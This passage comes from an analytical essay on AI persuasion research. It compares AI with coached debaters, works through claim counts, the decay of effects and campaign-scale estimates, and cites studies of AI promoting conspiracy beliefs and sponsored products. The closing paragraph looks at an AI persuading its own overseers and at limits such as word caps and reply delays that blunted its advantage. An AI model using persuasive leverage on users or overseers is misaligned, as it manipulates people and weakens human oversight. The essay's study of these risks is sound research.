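Developers train models to recall facts and write fluently for jobs such as answering questions and summarising documents. If those abilities also make the models persuasive, that is transfer of the kind Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements allows, because written persuasion also uses fast recall and fluent writing.

This result is weaker evidence for a common capacity behind all skills. A system with a better general understanding of people should have beaten the coached debaters even at human speed, but this system only tied with them. Its speed and memory made up for whatever it lacked in rhetorical skill.

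The constrained AI also kept part of its advantage. Judging by the averages, it wrote about 350 words per conversation and made about 12 checkable claims, while the coached debaters made between four and five claims in about 280 words. Even at human speed, the AI made about twice as many claims per word, yet it was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters' claims may have been more persuasive individually, or each additional claim may add less than the one before. An experiment that gave debaters the same facts to choose from would help distinguish these explanations.

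The models had already had some training relevant to persuasion. Their pretraining text included speeches, advertisements and arguments from online forums. Companies also commonly train models to write replies that people prefer, which is close to practice at pleasing a reader.

We could infer little about a system's ability to persuade from a superhuman proof, because proving theorems and persuading people have little in common. A system that recalls relevant facts far faster than people is likely to do well in written arguments about policy, where facts are useful and the other person is willing to read them. Fast recall would help much less in persuading a friend to end an unhappy relationship, since the friend already knows the facts.

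### Beating experts and moving people

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean persuading better than the best people, or persuading almost anyone of almost anything. The experiments support the claim that AI is superhuman in the first sense in one kind of written conversation. The second sense requires large absolute effects, and more than half of the participants who initially opposed a position still didn't support it after talking to AI.

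Human experts may also be an easy standard to beat. After thousands of conversations, the professional canvassers did no better than members of the public who had come through a three-week tournament. Canvassers see who signs up, but not how much they shifted the views of people who didn't. Debaters learn whether they convinced the judges, which is different from changing an opponent's mind. Neither group has had the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise.

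The best debaters within each group were also barely more persuasive than the others. The researchers put the typical spread between individuals at only about 0.7 points. We would expect this if persuasion has a low ceiling, but also if nobody has had the feedback needed to get much better.

AI's results show that a persuader that can write much faster than a person can be more persuasive than humans. At human speed, there may still be a ceiling close to the debaters' level, since coaching hardly improved the debaters and the constrained AI reached about the same level in a different way.

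A rough calculation suggests that supplying information faster can't raise the effect much further. Before coaching, the debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation and moved people 8.3 points. The AI made 37 and moved them about 12.9 points. Going from 3 to 37 is about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.3 points. To gain another five points this way, the AI would need about 15 times as many claims, or more than 500 in one conversation.

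Reading time also limits how much more persuasive an AI can become by writing more. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take about eight minutes to read at a normal speed. It could perhaps double that before people stopped reading. A much larger effect would have to come from something else, such as better arguments or many conversations with the same person.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

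#### Persuasion outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's superiority at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. Linch (2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Unlike most voters, participants in an experiment have agreed to spend several minutes reading about politics and are paid to do so.

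Suppose that 2% of the voters a campaign reaches agree to a 14-minute conversation. If AI moves those people by 13 points, the average attitude among all the voters reached shifts by 0.26 points, and several months later the shift is about 0.04. Elite debaters would produce an initial shift of 0.17 points. Getting twice as many people to talk to the debaters would raise that to 0.33, a larger gain than the campaign would get by replacing the debaters with AI.

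But the debaters would need nearly 4,700 hours to hold even the original 20,000 conversations, while AI could hold them all at once. That ability may therefore matter more than AI's lead in skill. The lack of visible effects is also weak evidence that AI isn't persuading anyone, because nobody could distinguish a change of 0.04 points from the effects of other influences on an election.

Persuasion can have larger absolute effects when people have no firm opinion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had people choose among five books. In the most effective condition, 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. In two other conditions, only 22% and 27% did. It is probably much easier to change someone's choice of book than their vote.

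### What researchers haven't tested

Nobody has yet run an equivalent spoken contest between AI and experts. A voice assistant can't deliver 300 words in a second, because the listener has to hear them one at a time, so AI would lose much of the advantage that helped it beat the debaters. Human experts might also gain from tone of voice and physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so that benefit may be small.

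The persuaders and participants were also strangers. A doctor or an old friend may be persuasive because of years of trust, which information can't quickly replace. An AI companion that someone talks to every day could also build trust, and repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data for studying this, from 770 Italian adults who each had four rounds of conversations with AI.

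There is also little evidence on persuading people who are resistant. Many participants disagreed with the AI at the start, but they had chosen to take part and had little to lose by changing their minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but their participants were people who were unsure about the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced the increase in belief. None of these studies tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests when a lot is at stake.

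Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which relies on deception. The distinction is hard to apply when listeners can't check the reasons. In the contest with human experts, participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

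An AI's overseers would usually know they were talking to an AI and could check its claims before acting. They could also limit its messages. A cap of about 50 words per reply and a delay of a minute and a half removed the tested AI's lead over the coached debaters. Such limits would make the system much less useful for work that needs long answers, and each overseer would still face an AI about as persuasive as an elite debater.
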